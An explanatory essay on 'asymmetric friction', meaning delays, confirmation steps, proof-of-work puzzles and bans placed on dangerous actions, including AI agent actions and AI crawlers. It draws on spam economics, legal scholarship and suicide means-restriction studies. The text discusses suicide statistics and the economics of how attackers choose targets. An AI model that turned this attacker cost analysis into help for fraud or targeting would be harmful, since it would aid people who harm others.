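# Asymmetric friction: making dangerous AI-assisted actions harder instead of banning them

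## What friction is and how it differs from a ban

Asymmetric friction is a way of designing AI systems so that ordinary actions stay easy while dangerous ones remain possible but require extra time, effort, money or exposure from the user. Suppose an engineer at a software company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out actions with tools such as a command line, to delete the production database, which holds the company's live customer data. The agent explains what the deletion will do, checks whether a recent backup exists and writes out the exact command, but does not run it. The engineer has to open a terminal, type the command and press enter. That same afternoon, the agent may have run several hundred other commands without requiring anyone to do anything.

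Friction is any extra time, effort, money or exposure that an allowed action requires. A ban is a rule or design under which a system refuses the action or somebody removes the means of doing it. If deleting the database were banned, the agent would refuse to help, or the company would remove everyone's ability to delete it. The difference matters most to people with a good reason to act. An engineer retiring an old product would lose a minute or two to friction, but would need an exception or a workaround under a ban.

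Time, effort, money and exposure don't always rise together. Typing the command takes little time or effort and no money. Exposure may be the largest part, because if the company logs commands, the deletion appears under the engineer's own account and nobody can blame the agent for it later. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a mild example in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009). Anyone could publish a post on the blog Overcoming Bias by emailing it to a moderator and getting approval, but very few people did. When the site Less Wrong let people post directly, they posted a great deal. Alexander, who had also held back, attributes this partly to the aggravation and partly to the awkwardness of drawing attention to himself.

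Friction can be asymmetric between actions or between people. It is asymmetric between actions when the engineer needs no extra step to read a table but does need one to delete the database. It is asymmetric between people when an obstacle weighs more on someone who means harm than on someone who doesn't. A design can have either kind without the other. Typing the deletion command takes a saboteur about a minute, the same as an honest engineer, so the step protects against an agent's mistake or an engineer's haste but hardly at all against sabotage. A 1992 proposal against junk mail by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor is asymmetric only between people. As *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes it, the sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for every email. Every email takes the same amount of work, but someone who sends a few dozen a day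 barely notices, while a spammer who sends millions can no longer make a profit.

"Asymmetric friction" is not an established term. *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) lists the names that researchers have used for helpful obstacles in software, including design frictions, microboundaries, programmed inefficiencies, seamful design and slow design. The nearest match in the legal literature has the opposite meaning. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) use the phrase "asymmetric use of friction" to describe phone settings that make location tracking easy to leave on and tedious to turn off.

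### From default to impossible

*Levels of Friction* (Mowshowitz, 2025) divides the range from automatic to impossible actions into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Level 0 actions are automatic, the default or heavily subsidised. Level 1 actions are legal, common and advertised, and level 2 actions are available but annoying. Level 3 covers actions that are illegal or tricky enough to risk real legal trouble or a big loss of status. Level 4 covers crimes that the authorities actively try to stop, such as murder, and level 5 covers acts such as terrorism that governments would go to extreme lengths to prevent. Level 6 actions are physically impossible.

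A legal ban starts at 3 on this scale. Asymmetric friction means keeping dangerous actions at 2 and the rest at 0 or 1. Mowshowitz recommends roughly that: destructive things belong at 2 or higher, and above their useful alternatives. He also holds that friction is bad by default, so the burden of proof is on whoever adds it. An AI model's refusal is harder to place. If the refusal holds, it works like level 6 within that product. But a user who can turn to another model or a search engine only has to switch, so for that user the refusal works as friction rather than a ban.

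Mowshowitz's main example is sports gambling in the United States, which went from level 2 to level 1 when betting apps arrived on phones and advertisements for them filled sports broadcasts. Participation rose sharply. He would like it returned to level 2, with betting at physical venues, but not moved to level 3. The example is decent evidence that an annoying step restrains people more than no step does. It is much weaker evidence that annoyance works better than prohibition, since that comparison would need a place that moved between levels 2 and 3. Mowshowitz only asserts that prohibiting vices backfires.

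Alexander's essay describes the psychology of friction, though it may not fully explain it. LessWrong's *Trivial Inconvenience* page defines a trivial inconvenience as one that takes few resources to overcome but has a disproportionate effect on people's decisions. Shops offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television because they expect that many buyers will never fill in the form. China's internet censorship is a starker example. Alexander got around it in an internet café with a free proxy, and reckons that Chinese users have dozens of ways to do the same. According to Alexander, the government tolerates this because a little inconvenience stops casual browsing, and the people who persist already distrust the government.

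Alexander admits he has no unifying theory of why small obstacles work so well, and the cases are anecdotes. In all of them, though, the people who give up are the ones who did not care very much. This matters for dangerous actions because someone guarding against a rare catastrophe cannot tolerate a minority of determined attackers as easily as a censor can tolerate a minority of determined readers.

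### Labour as an unwritten safeguard

Most of the friction that protects people was not designed to do so. The legal scholar Harry Surden made this argument about privacy in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). Surden starts from Lawrence Lessig's observation that law, markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world all regulate behaviour. They do this by changing how difficult or unappealing an action is. A fence is an explicit structural constraint because somebody built it to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that prevents something even though nobody created it for that purpose.

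Surden gives the example of paper court records, which were public and often contained social security numbers and financial details. To find one, a person had to visit the records office, request large files from a clerk and read through thousands of pages. This was possible but took too much work to do often, so society never had to decide whether the information deserved legal protection. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, that practical protection disappeared without a vote by any legislature. Surden suggests treating such a loss as if lawmakers had repealed a privacy statute, and asking whether they would have wanted to.

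He also compares structure with law in a way that bears directly on friction and bans. A law leaves the forbidden act possible and attaches an expected cost to it:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of conviction × penalty

If an offender has a one in ten chance of being detected, an even chance of then being convicted, and a fine of $10,000, the expected fine is $500, and someone who stands to gain more than that may break the law anyway. Structural constraints act beforehand. For example, software that caps a car's speed at 100 miles an hour prevents faster driving without any police, provided that the driver can't disable it. Friction also acts beforehand, but like a law, it doesn't stop everyone. Everyone who takes the action faces the added difficulty immediately, innocent or not, whereas a legal penalty comes later and only to people the authorities catch.

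AI extends Surden's pattern to a much wider range of activities, because the latent constraint in many of them was human labour. Mowshowitz argues that current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1, or nearly to 0. Applying for software jobs used to be tedious enough that employers could advertise a post and read the applications they received. Now AI-assisted applications flood the public portals, and people apply through them without success. Lawsuits are expensive and unpleasant to file, and courts depend on this more than they admit. If AI does the drafting, many more threats to sue become credible. Defendants get cheaper help too, but Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. The same reasoning applies to fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, where full defence was always too expensive and potential victims relied on attackers not making the effort.

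These are one commentator's observations and forecasts, not backed by measurements, and the forecast about courts is less certain than the report about job portals. But the mechanism is hard to dispute. An agent that runs whatever command it has just written also removes a minute's work of reading and typing, during which the engineer might have noticed it was the wrong database.

Surden adds that latent constraints block harmless and even useful conduct along with the harmful kind. Paper archives, for example, obstructed historians as much as identity thieves. When technology removes such a barrier, lawmakers can define the conduct they object to and restore the obstacle for that conduct alone, which burdens society less than the old barrier did. This is the strongest argument for making friction asymmetric, but it depends on being able to tell dangerous actions from the rest.

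### Adding the cost on purpose

Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist, build on Surden's work by asking how to create the replacement. They found that engineers were already slowing systems down deliberately. They call a design desirably inefficient when it uses more time, energy or space than a basic problem requires in order to solve a related "enhanced" problem, one where success depends on human judgment. For example, delivering email is a basic problem, but delivering it without spam is an enhanced one because people have to decide what counts as spam. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This adds a delay of 350 microseconds, enough to deny high-speed traders the head start they use to get in front of other people's trades. A software delay would have cost less, but every order sent through the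 cable has to wait, and outsiders can inspect the cable.

The iPhone passcode lock shows how finely a designer can adjust friction. In the version that Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong guesses bring no delay. The fifth brings a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. An owner who remembers the code on the sixth try has lost one minute, while a thief who guesses wrong nine times must wait 96 minutes in total before trying again. If the owner has turned on the right setting, the phone erases its data after the tenth wrong guess, and the friction becomes a ban. The system will sometimes delay an owner who fumbles the code seven times or admit a thief who guesses it on the fifth try. Ohm and Frankle accept these errors and see it as an advantage that the designer can adjust the delays later.

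They think regulators could do the same, and contrast the usual policy "lever", which is either on or off, with a "dial" that has settings between permitted and forbidden. Their main example is a legally required delay of about four minutes on facial recognition services, which they call a server on Mars. A stalker could no longer learn a stranger's name before the stranger had walked past, while someone sorting family photographs would hardly mind the wait. Four minutes would be too short to stop someone who watches a child in a park for an hour, so the regulator would have to lengthen the delay.

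The obvious drawback of friction is waste. The time one person loses doesn't benefit anyone else, so Mowshowitz prefers a tax, which at least raises money that can be used. Ohm and Frankle concede the waste. They cite an estimate that captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell humans from bots, take up 150,000 hours a day. But they argue that a tax needs a central collector, which email doesn't have, whereas a recipient's computer can check a solved puzzle by itself.

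Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, writing five years later, are more interested in what the law would allow. They define friction as resistance that slows people down and gives them room to think, and they treat it only as a means to other ends. Their main example is the speed bump, which is harder on drivers the faster they go. Research in many countries has found that speed bumps reduce speeds and pedestrian injuries, though they can also delay ambulances. Frischmann and Benesch propose six parameters for comparing such measures, beginning with the type of friction, its direct effect on the people who meet it, and the design that produces it.

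The legal argument concerns the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, under which American courts have struck down many attempts to regulate speech. Courts are more lenient towards content-neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on megaphones at night or a permit requirement for marches. Frischmann and Benesch argue that much mandatory friction online could qualify. For example, a required delay before any post goes out to a very large audience might pass. Asymmetric friction is harder to defend this way because it singles out dangerous actions. When the action is asking for or receiving information, a law would often have to single it out by subject, and would then probably lose the more lenient test. Legislators face this problem, but an AI company that chooses to add friction to its own product does not.

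### Sludge

Designers are usually told that friction is bad. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces this view to the standard advice in behavioural policy, "make it easy", and objects that too much ease can worsen impulsive behaviour. There is still a serious argument for the advice, because some friction keeps people from something they want or are entitled to, with no matching benefit. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "sludge" for this kind of friction. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a study of financial interfaces, gives the standard example of a subscription whose cancel option is deep in a menu. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against Amazon over a process that took more steps to cancel than to enrol. Paperwork for public benefits can also screen out people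 who qualify.

Researchers define manipulative design partly by asymmetry, meaning that the option that suits the provider is easier to choose than the alternative. A safety measure that makes one action harder than another looks the same from the outside, so an observer has to check who benefits. Having to type out a deletion command takes a minute, but the delay is useful if it saves the user's company from losing its data. An AI company could also make it laborious for users to export their conversations to a competitor's product and call that security.

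There is also no agreed measure of how much friction is too much. *Redesigning Trust* notes that neither the regulations nor the literature explains in operational terms what makes cancelling "as simple as" signing up, so regulators judge case by case. When a rule compares two actions, regulators at least have something to count. William McGeveran, a law professor whom Ohm and Frankle discuss, proposed such a rule for social media, under which sharing the fact that one watched a film should never be easier than watching it. A dangerous request to an AI system has no such natural comparison, and the right amount of friction depends on how much harm the friction prevents.

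### Forms of friction

The main forms of friction differ in the kind of burden they add and in how close they come to a ban. An interlock blocks an action completely until a safety condition is met, while an approval prompt takes one click, and users give each prompt less attention as prompts accumulate.

| Form | What it adds | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time before the action takes effect | A phone locks for a minute after a fifth wrong passcode | An agent waits an hour before a bulk deletion, so that someone can cancel it |
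| Quantity limit | A cap on how much a person can obtain or do at one time | A cash machine has a daily withdrawal limit | An agent can send only a set number of emails a day |
| Interlock | A safety condition that must hold before the machine operates | A microwave oven will not run with its door open | An agent cannot release new code until the tests pass |
| Approval prompt | A decision by a human to allow or refuse | A bank asks a customer to confirm a large transfer | A coding agent asks before it changes files outside the project |
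| Manual step | Work that the human has to do in person | A lawyer drafts a will and the client signs it by hand | An agent writes the deletion command and the engineer runs it |
| Screening | Identification, a fee or proof of need | A car rental desk asks for a driving licence | A developer opens sensitive security tools only to users who have identified themselves |

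## How an added cost changes who acts and how much harm follows

Every form of friction in the table above raises the cost of an action, so one model covers them all. Let v be the value a person expects from an action and c its ordinary cost, both in the same unit. The person acts if v is greater than c. Friction adds a cost f, so the person acts only if v is greater than c + f. It therefore stops only the people whose v lies between c and c + f.

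We can measure v in minutes, as the longest time someone would spend to get the result. Suppose an action takes 5 minutes and friction adds 10. Someone who would spend up to 12 minutes now gives up, while someone who would spend an hour carries on. Someone who would spend only 3 minutes was never going to act. The effect of the friction therefore depends on how many people have a limit between 5 and 15 minutes. If nearly everyone who wants the result would spend a whole day on it, adding 10 minutes will stop very few of them.

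Economists use the same model to study crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher punishment. If that view is right, f has an advantage over a legal penalty because it is certain.

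The inequality applies to legitimate users too, so an engineer with only a minor reason to delete an old database may not bother. But f can differ between people. Logging a command may put a saboteur's career at risk without affecting an honest engineer. If f is the same for everyone, whether friction deters someone depends only on how much they want the result.

The model is weaker at predicting how large f will feel. Buyers who never claim their $200 rebate either find the form far more burdensome than the time it takes would suggest, or never weigh the form against the money. A designer who wants to know how many people an obstacle will stop has to measure that directly, because the time the obstacle takes doesn't predict it.

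### Four groups of people

People who cause harm by accident don't want the harmful result. An engineer who deletes the production database thinking it is a test copy has put a high v on the wrong action. Friction helps by making the engineer look again. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) shows a typical design, a dialog box that makes users type "delete account" before deletion. What the obstacle shows the user probably matters more here than how long it takes. A 20-second wait in front of a blank screen takes longer than typing the name of the database, but it is less likely to help the engineer spot the mistake.

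Impulsive people want the result only for a while, so their v starts high and falls. An employee who has just lost a job and wants to wipe the team's shared files might gladly spend two hours on it that evening, so an extra ten minutes of work would achieve little. A 24-hour wait could prevent the deletion if the anger fades first.

High-volume actors, such as spammers, make only a small net gain on each act, so a small f can exceed it.

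A determined actor wants the harmful result enough to plan for it and accept the added friction. For this person, v is far above c + f at any level of friction ordinary users would tolerate. The groups can overlap. A criminal gang may be both high-volume and determined, and an impulsive person who is still angry after a waiting period may become determined.

### Paying once or paying 100,000 times

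If each action requires an extra 30-second step, someone who acts 10 times loses 5 minutes, and someone who acts 100,000 times loses 833 hours, or almost five weeks without sleep. Someone who needs to act only once to cause a catastrophe is delayed by 30 seconds.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains why the middle case is so vulnerable. An attacker who wants money needs the average gain per target, including all the targets that yield nothing, to exceed the average cost. Most of the attacks that reach ordinary internet users satisfy this because they are scalable, which means that doubling the number of targets hardly raises the total cost:

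C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Any cost the attacker must pay again for each target breaks this condition. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. Profits from mass attacks can be surprisingly small. Herley cites an estimate that the owners of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, earned $2.7 million from sending a third of the world's spam in 2010.

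A cost per target also means the attacker must choose targets carefully. Suppose the attacker needs at least one success in 20 attempts to break even, but only one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim. The attacker then needs a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley notes that even after decades of work on the test, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Many attacks that would work technically are therefore unprofitable.

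Herley treated researching individual targets as labour that doesn't scale. If an AI agent can do this research for a few cents, details such as the name of a target's dog may become worth finding.

Herley acknowledges that the argument covers only attackers who want money. The profit constraint disappears for someone who puts an enormous value on the damage itself. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, finds that even among attackers who want money, those who put effort into each target must go after people of higher than average value. Friction on each act has the least effect on someone who has picked a single valuable target.

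### Charging for email in computing time

Dwork and Naor's plan to make senders' computers solve a puzzle for each email was an early attempt to exploit this difference in volume. Dwork and Naor, in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), the published version of the 1992 proposal, wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit" access to a resource. One of them had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They called the puzzle a pricing function and set three conditions for it:

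1. It is moderately easy to compute.
2. Anyone can check the answer easily.
3. There is no bulk discount, so solving it for many messages costs about as much per message as solving it once.

Their simplest candidate uses square roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. The sender's computer turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x. It looks for a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by a very large prime. If the prime is 1,024 bits long, finding y takes about a thousand multiplications, but the recipient's computer can check it with one. Because x depends on the address and the time, a spammer can't reuse an answer for another recipient. If each answer takes 10 seconds, a personal letter is barely delayed, but 100,000 advertisements take about 278 hours of computing.

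In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton made two calculations of how long the puzzle would have to take. In the first, the spammer buys computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if sending became harder. At that price, a computer must send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the puzzle has to take about 43 seconds to limit each computer to that number.

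In the second calculation, the spammer uses a million hijacked computers. Their owners pay for the machines and the electricity, so the puzzle costs the spammer almost nothing, and the only limit on volume is how many puzzles each computer can solve in a day. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day in 2004. To keep spam down to 1 percent of that, each hijacked computer could send no more than 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

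Both limits look generous for the average computer, which sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day that needed a puzzle, but some people sent many more. Laurie and Clayton examined one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limit for hijacked machines would have blocked 1.56 percent of these customers, and the limit for spammers who pay for their computers would have blocked 0.62 percent, after an allowance for spammers buying faster ones. The figures rose to 13 and 5 percent when emails were counted by the hour, because many people switch on a computer just before they send their mail. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders need and what spammers can afford, but they found a factor of only 4 or 8.

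The numbers date from 2004, and the figure of a million hijacked machines was a guess based on the spread of one virus. The puzzle was meant to impose f on the spammer, but the spammer could pass it to somebody else, and that objection doesn't depend on the numbers.

Defenders of the idea replied that not every email needs to require the same amount of computation. Adam Back, who independently invented a similar scheme called hashcash, objected that the calculation ignored the option of requiring proof-of-work only for a first contact. Laurie replied in a mailing-list message, *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), that such additions bring "lots of complications" and that the figures showed proof-of-work could not be a complete solution by itself. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu proposed hard puzzles for newcomers and known spammers and easier ones for senders with a clean record.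 One security company had found that more than 95 percent of the email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. Liu's system would still work if spammers' costs were ten or twenty times lower than those of honest senders. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but it relies mainly on the reputation system to tell senders apart, and the puzzle only determines how much computation each sender must do.

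Websites have since revived proof-of-work against AI crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk. The best-known tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it shows the page. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), calculated what this costs a crawler. In the default setting, one solution takes about 65,000 simple computations and gives access for a week. A small free cloud computer does about 2 million a second, so it would need about six minutes a week, at a cost of approximately $0, to get access to all of the roughly 11,500 sites that Ormandy assumed were using Anubis.

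Anubis does not meet Dwork and Naor's third condition, because a crawler can solve one puzzle and then read thousands of pages. Zakaria (2026) calls the result a regressive tax in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*. Human visitors wait a few seconds on each new site, and longer on old phones. If people solve 10 million puzzles a day at 2 seconds each, they lose about 230 person-years every year. According to Anubis's own documentation, as reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), proof-of-work should only supplement stronger checks.

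In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the price by replacing the computation with word puzzles that require long reasoning from a language model. Solving a puzzle cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating it. But a web agent solved all of the puzzles in 2 to 5 minutes, while human participants took 11 minutes to solve only some. A service that gave these puzzles to everyone would therefore slow people down more than agents.

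### Fewer acts, almost as much harm

The number of acts that friction prevents can be a very misleading measure of the harm it prevents. In an invented example, people commit 1,000 harmful acts in a year. Each act by a determined person does 100 units of harm, and every other act does 1.

| Group | Acts | Share stopped | Acts stopped | Harm per act | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 400 | 90% | 360 | 1 | 360 |
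| Impulsive | 300 | 50% | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| High-volume | 250 | 70% | 175 | 1 | 175 |
| Determined | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 69% | 687.5 | | 935 of 5,950 |

The number of acts falls by 69 percent, but harm falls by only 16 percent. A company could truthfully report the first figure while its users remained nearly as unsafe as before. Even if better friction of the same kind stopped every accidental, impulsive and high-volume act, harm would fall by only 20 percent. Stopping a quarter of the determined acts instead of a twentieth, with the other shares unchanged, would reduce harm by a third.

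The result depends on which group does the most harm. If each accidental act did 100 units of harm and every other act did 1, the same friction would reduce harm by 89 percent. This assumption may be closer to the truth for an agent that deletes databases, where the most likely disaster is a mistake. The first version seems closer for help with weapons.

Friction can stop determined actors in a way that the threshold model leaves out. Even if they are willing to pay f, they may get caught while paying it. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a series of n obstacles that each take an attacker time τ to overcome, while defenders detect attackers at a rate λ. The chance of getting past all of them unnoticed is

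e^(−λτn)

If each obstacle takes an hour and defenders detect intruders at an average rate of one an hour, an attacker has a 37 percent chance of passing one obstacle unnoticed, but only a 5 percent chance of passing three. In this model, obstacles can also stop large numbers of attackers. In a version where attackers learn from their failures, 100,000 of them each face 15 obstacles that take about 20 attempts each to break, and defenders notice 5 percent of attempts. The chance that any attacker succeeds is under 5 percent.

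These results hold only if someone is watching and able to respond. If λ is zero, the attacker always gets through eventually. The obstacles also have to fail independently, because fifteen confirmation screens that the same trick defeats amount to one obstacle.

### When people switch

So far the people who give up have simply gone away. In reality they may look for another route to the same result. If that route costs an extra g, a person can pay either f or g and will choose the smaller:

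effective friction = min(f, g)

Suppose an AI service delays a risky request by an hour, and a rival service does the same job with 5 minutes of extra effort. The effective friction is 5 minutes because users can switch, so raising the delay from an hour to a day won't deter any more people. For some requests, the rival may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

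g varies between people, so some stay, some switch and some give up. Let H be the harm before friction, d the share of harmful acts that friction diverts from the original route, and s the share of diverted people who switch to a substitute. Let r be the harm of a substitute act relative to an original one, and suppose for simplicity that the original acts are all equally harmful. The acts that continue as before do H(1 − d) of harm, and the substitutes add H × d × s × r. Together:

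harm after = H[1 − d(1 − sr)]

If friction diverts half the acts (d = 0.5) and 60 percent of the people diverted switch (s = 0.6) to something 30 percent as harmful (r = 0.3), harm falls to 0.59H. Suicides in Sri Lanka fell after the government withdrew the most toxic pesticides, and the usual explanation is also that people switched to less harmful substitutes. With the same d and s, a substitute that is twice as harmful (r = 2) raises harm to 1.10H. Friction increases total harm when sr is greater than 1, so with 60 percent switching, the substitute has to be at least 1.67 times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

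A substitute can be worse because it is more destructive or because nobody is monitoring it. Mowshowitz warns against adding friction to orderly, legible activities when doing so makes disorderly alternatives relatively easier. If an AI company logs dangerous requests and also makes them tedious, some users may switch to a tool that keeps no logs.

*Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how crawlers swamped the online library catalogue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in late 2024. The catalogue received 15 searches combining "Finnish" and "Music" in all of November, then 11,329 on 4 December alone. The librarians blocked any address that combined an implausible number of search filters, and weekly requests fell by 81 percent, from 3.6 million to 673,000. Substitution followed after almost a month,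 when the crawlers' queries changed to stay below the limit.

When traffic then arrived from China, the librarians briefly banned every Chinese address. The traffic almost immediately shifted to Brazil and, when they banned Brazil, to other parts of South America and Europe. The crawlers apparently had a vast pool of addresses to draw on, so g was close to zero, and so was the effective friction of banning a whole country. An automatic browser check on the most demanding searches worked much better. It applied to off-campus visitors from every country, and the load on the servers returned to normal within hours. Only two incidents affected legitimate users in the first four months.

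### A ban as a very large f

The same equations apply to a ban. For a legal ban, f is the expected penalty, such as the $500 in Surden's comparison. If users can talk an AI model out of a refusal, f is the time that takes. If they can't, f on that route is larger than anyone's v, and the effective friction equals g.

A fully effective ban therefore diverts everyone, so d = 1 and the formula becomes harm after = H × s × r. If 60 percent still switch, the mild substitute leaves 0.18H, compared with 0.59H under friction, and the harmful substitute produces 1.20H instead of 1.10H. In both cases the ban changes harm in the same direction as friction, but by more. In practice s would probably rise, because mild friction diverts the people who care least, while a ban also diverts people who care enough to look for another route. If 80 percent switched, harm would be 0.24H with the mild substitute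 and 1.60H with the harmful one.

Legitimate users also lose more under a ban. Each loses at most f to friction, but a ban takes g from them if another route exists, and otherwise everything they would have gained. Suppose 10,000 people a year have a good reason to take an action that gains each of them the equivalent of three hours. Adding a one-minute step would take 167 hours from them in total, while a ban with no alternative would lose them 30,000. A ban can still be worth that loss when the harm is catastrophic and determined people have no good second route.

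## Evidence from barriers, locks, waiting periods and bans

The harm that an obstacle prevents depends on how many people it turns away, how many of them find another route, and how harmful that route is. Suicide researchers have tried to measure all three for decades. Governments have put up barriers on bridges, handed out locks, delayed purchases and banned products, and death records show how deaths changed afterwards. Researchers call these measures means restriction because they make a dangerous means harder to reach or remove it. Means restriction includes both friction and bans, and Sri Lanka has tried one of each against the same danger.

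### Short crises and preferred methods

Means restriction can work because a suicidal crisis is often short and people tend to have one method in mind. The value a person puts on the act, v, may be very high one evening and much lower the next day. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, and note that people often lose heart when their preferred method is unavailable. A restriction can therefore lead a person to make no attempt, make one later, or use something less lethal. Using a less lethal method helps even if the crisis doesn't pass, because it lowers r, the harm of the substitute in the substitution formula.

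Lim and colleagues compared suicide rates before and after 29 restrictions on poisons. Deaths from the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by all other methods fell by a median of only 0.09. If everyone had switched to an equally lethal method, deaths by other methods would have risen by about as much as deaths from the restricted poison fell.

They also plotted the two changes against each other. A slope of −1 would have meant complete substitution, and they found −0.06, which they interpret as no sign of substitution. This second test is weaker than it looks because deaths by other methods rise and fall for many reasons, and Lim and colleagues put these noisy numbers on the horizontal axis, which flattens the line even if many people switch methods.

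The results from some individual countries are less reassuring. When household gas became less toxic in the second half of the twentieth century, suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries with usable figures, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of them. Over roughly a decade, total suicides fell by a third in England and Wales and rose by 31 percent in the Netherlands. Lim and colleagues attribute the increases to unrelated trends. They may be right, but we can't tell from the Dutch figures how many people switched methods and how many would have died anyway.

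### Barriers

The widest survey of this evidence is *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review of 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies in 32 countries. Physical barriers at places such as bridges had the largest effects. The highest-rated review of barriers pooled 12 studies and found a rate ratio of 0.09, meaning that the death rate at the protected sites fell by 91 percent after the barriers were installed. Another review found a 76 percent decrease. Full barriers worked better than partial ones.

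A barrier is close to a ban at one bridge, but across the city it is friction, since people can go somewhere else, and some apparently do. One of the reviews found that deaths fell by 86 percent at protected sites and rose by 44 percent at similar sites nearby. Lim and colleagues cite the net result, a fall of 28 percent. That is still a large benefit, but counting deaths only at the bridge would greatly overstate it. A separate analysis of seven studies found "no significant increase" at other sites, but its central estimate was a rise of 46 percent, and the data were too sparse to distinguish a small fall from a more than twofold rise. Doors along railway platforms seem to do better. Steeg and colleagues found no evidence that the doors moved deaths to other stations, although few studies had examined this.

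Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. This is less serious than it sounds, because the rating applies to the reviewers' methods and two serious lapses are enough to trigger it. The usual lapses were not registering a protocol in advance and not listing the reasons for excluding each study. Several reviews date from before or just after 2011, when a public register for such protocols opened.

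Overlap is a more serious problem for the barrier results. Ten reviews covered barriers, but they drew on only 22 studies. On the overlap measure that Steeg and colleagues use, anything above 15 percent is very high, and the barrier reviews scored 35 percent, which means the average study appears in about four of the ten reviews. The reviews are therefore closer to one body of evidence than to ten, and that evidence comes from a few well-known sites in rich countries. The effect at those sites is so large that it is probably real, but it is less certain that a barrier at an ordinary bridge would save as many lives.

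Results for other measures were mixed. Hospital admissions fell after Britain limited paracetamol pack sizes, but reviewers disagreed about whether deaths did. Firearm restrictions had small effects, and the studies were often poor. Bans on highly hazardous pesticides did better. In a recent, highly rated review, total suicides fell by 7 to 45 percent after such bans.

### Locked boxes in Sri Lanka

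Many farming families in rural Asia keep pesticides at home. The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention promoted lockable storage boxes to prevent poisonings. Pilot projects had found that farmers liked the boxes, but nobody had tested whether they worked.

In *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) ran a trial in 180 villages with about 224,000 people. They chose 90 villages at random and offered a lockable container to every household that farmed or had recently kept pesticides. About 95 percent of those households received one. The design was based on four years of pilot work, and researchers returned after two weeks to check that each container was in place. After that, they mostly limited contact to posters and a reminder at farmers'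 meetings every six months, because no government could afford to keep visiting every home.

Over the next three years, hospitals, police and coroners recorded 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with containers and 641 in the others. The rate was 7 percent lower in the villages with containers (rate ratio 0.93, 95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08), but the data fit anything from a 20 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. The trial was large enough to detect the one-third reduction that Pearson and colleagues had planned for, and there was clearly no such reduction. Deaths did not fall either, with 82 suicides by all methods in the villages with containers and 67 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

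The figures don't give much support to the obvious explanation that families stopped using the locks. By year three, 53 percent of surveyed households in the storage group locked pesticides away sometimes or always, compared with 5 percent in the other group. Only 61 percent of the storage group had any pesticides to lock up, so most households that needed the lock used it at least some of the time. The containers were also no more effective in the first year, when they were new, than in the third.

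A lock only delays people who can't get the key. An earlier pilot found that households struggled to keep the key hidden from vulnerable members, and in some families the person in crisis was presumably the farmer who kept it. Others could have bought pesticide from a local shop or found it at a neighbour's house. The trial can't show how often each of these happened, because the researchers who recorded the cases did not ask about the containers. Pearson and colleagues did not want those researchers to know which group a patient belonged to.

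The lock also left most of the work to the protector, who had to lock the storage box after every use, hide the key, and replace the lock when it broke. Pearson and colleagues call this "persistent and lifelong effort". A phone that locks after five wrong guesses requires no effort from its owner. The "sometimes or always" category would also include a household that left the box open every other day, and a short crisis may well fall on a day when it was open.

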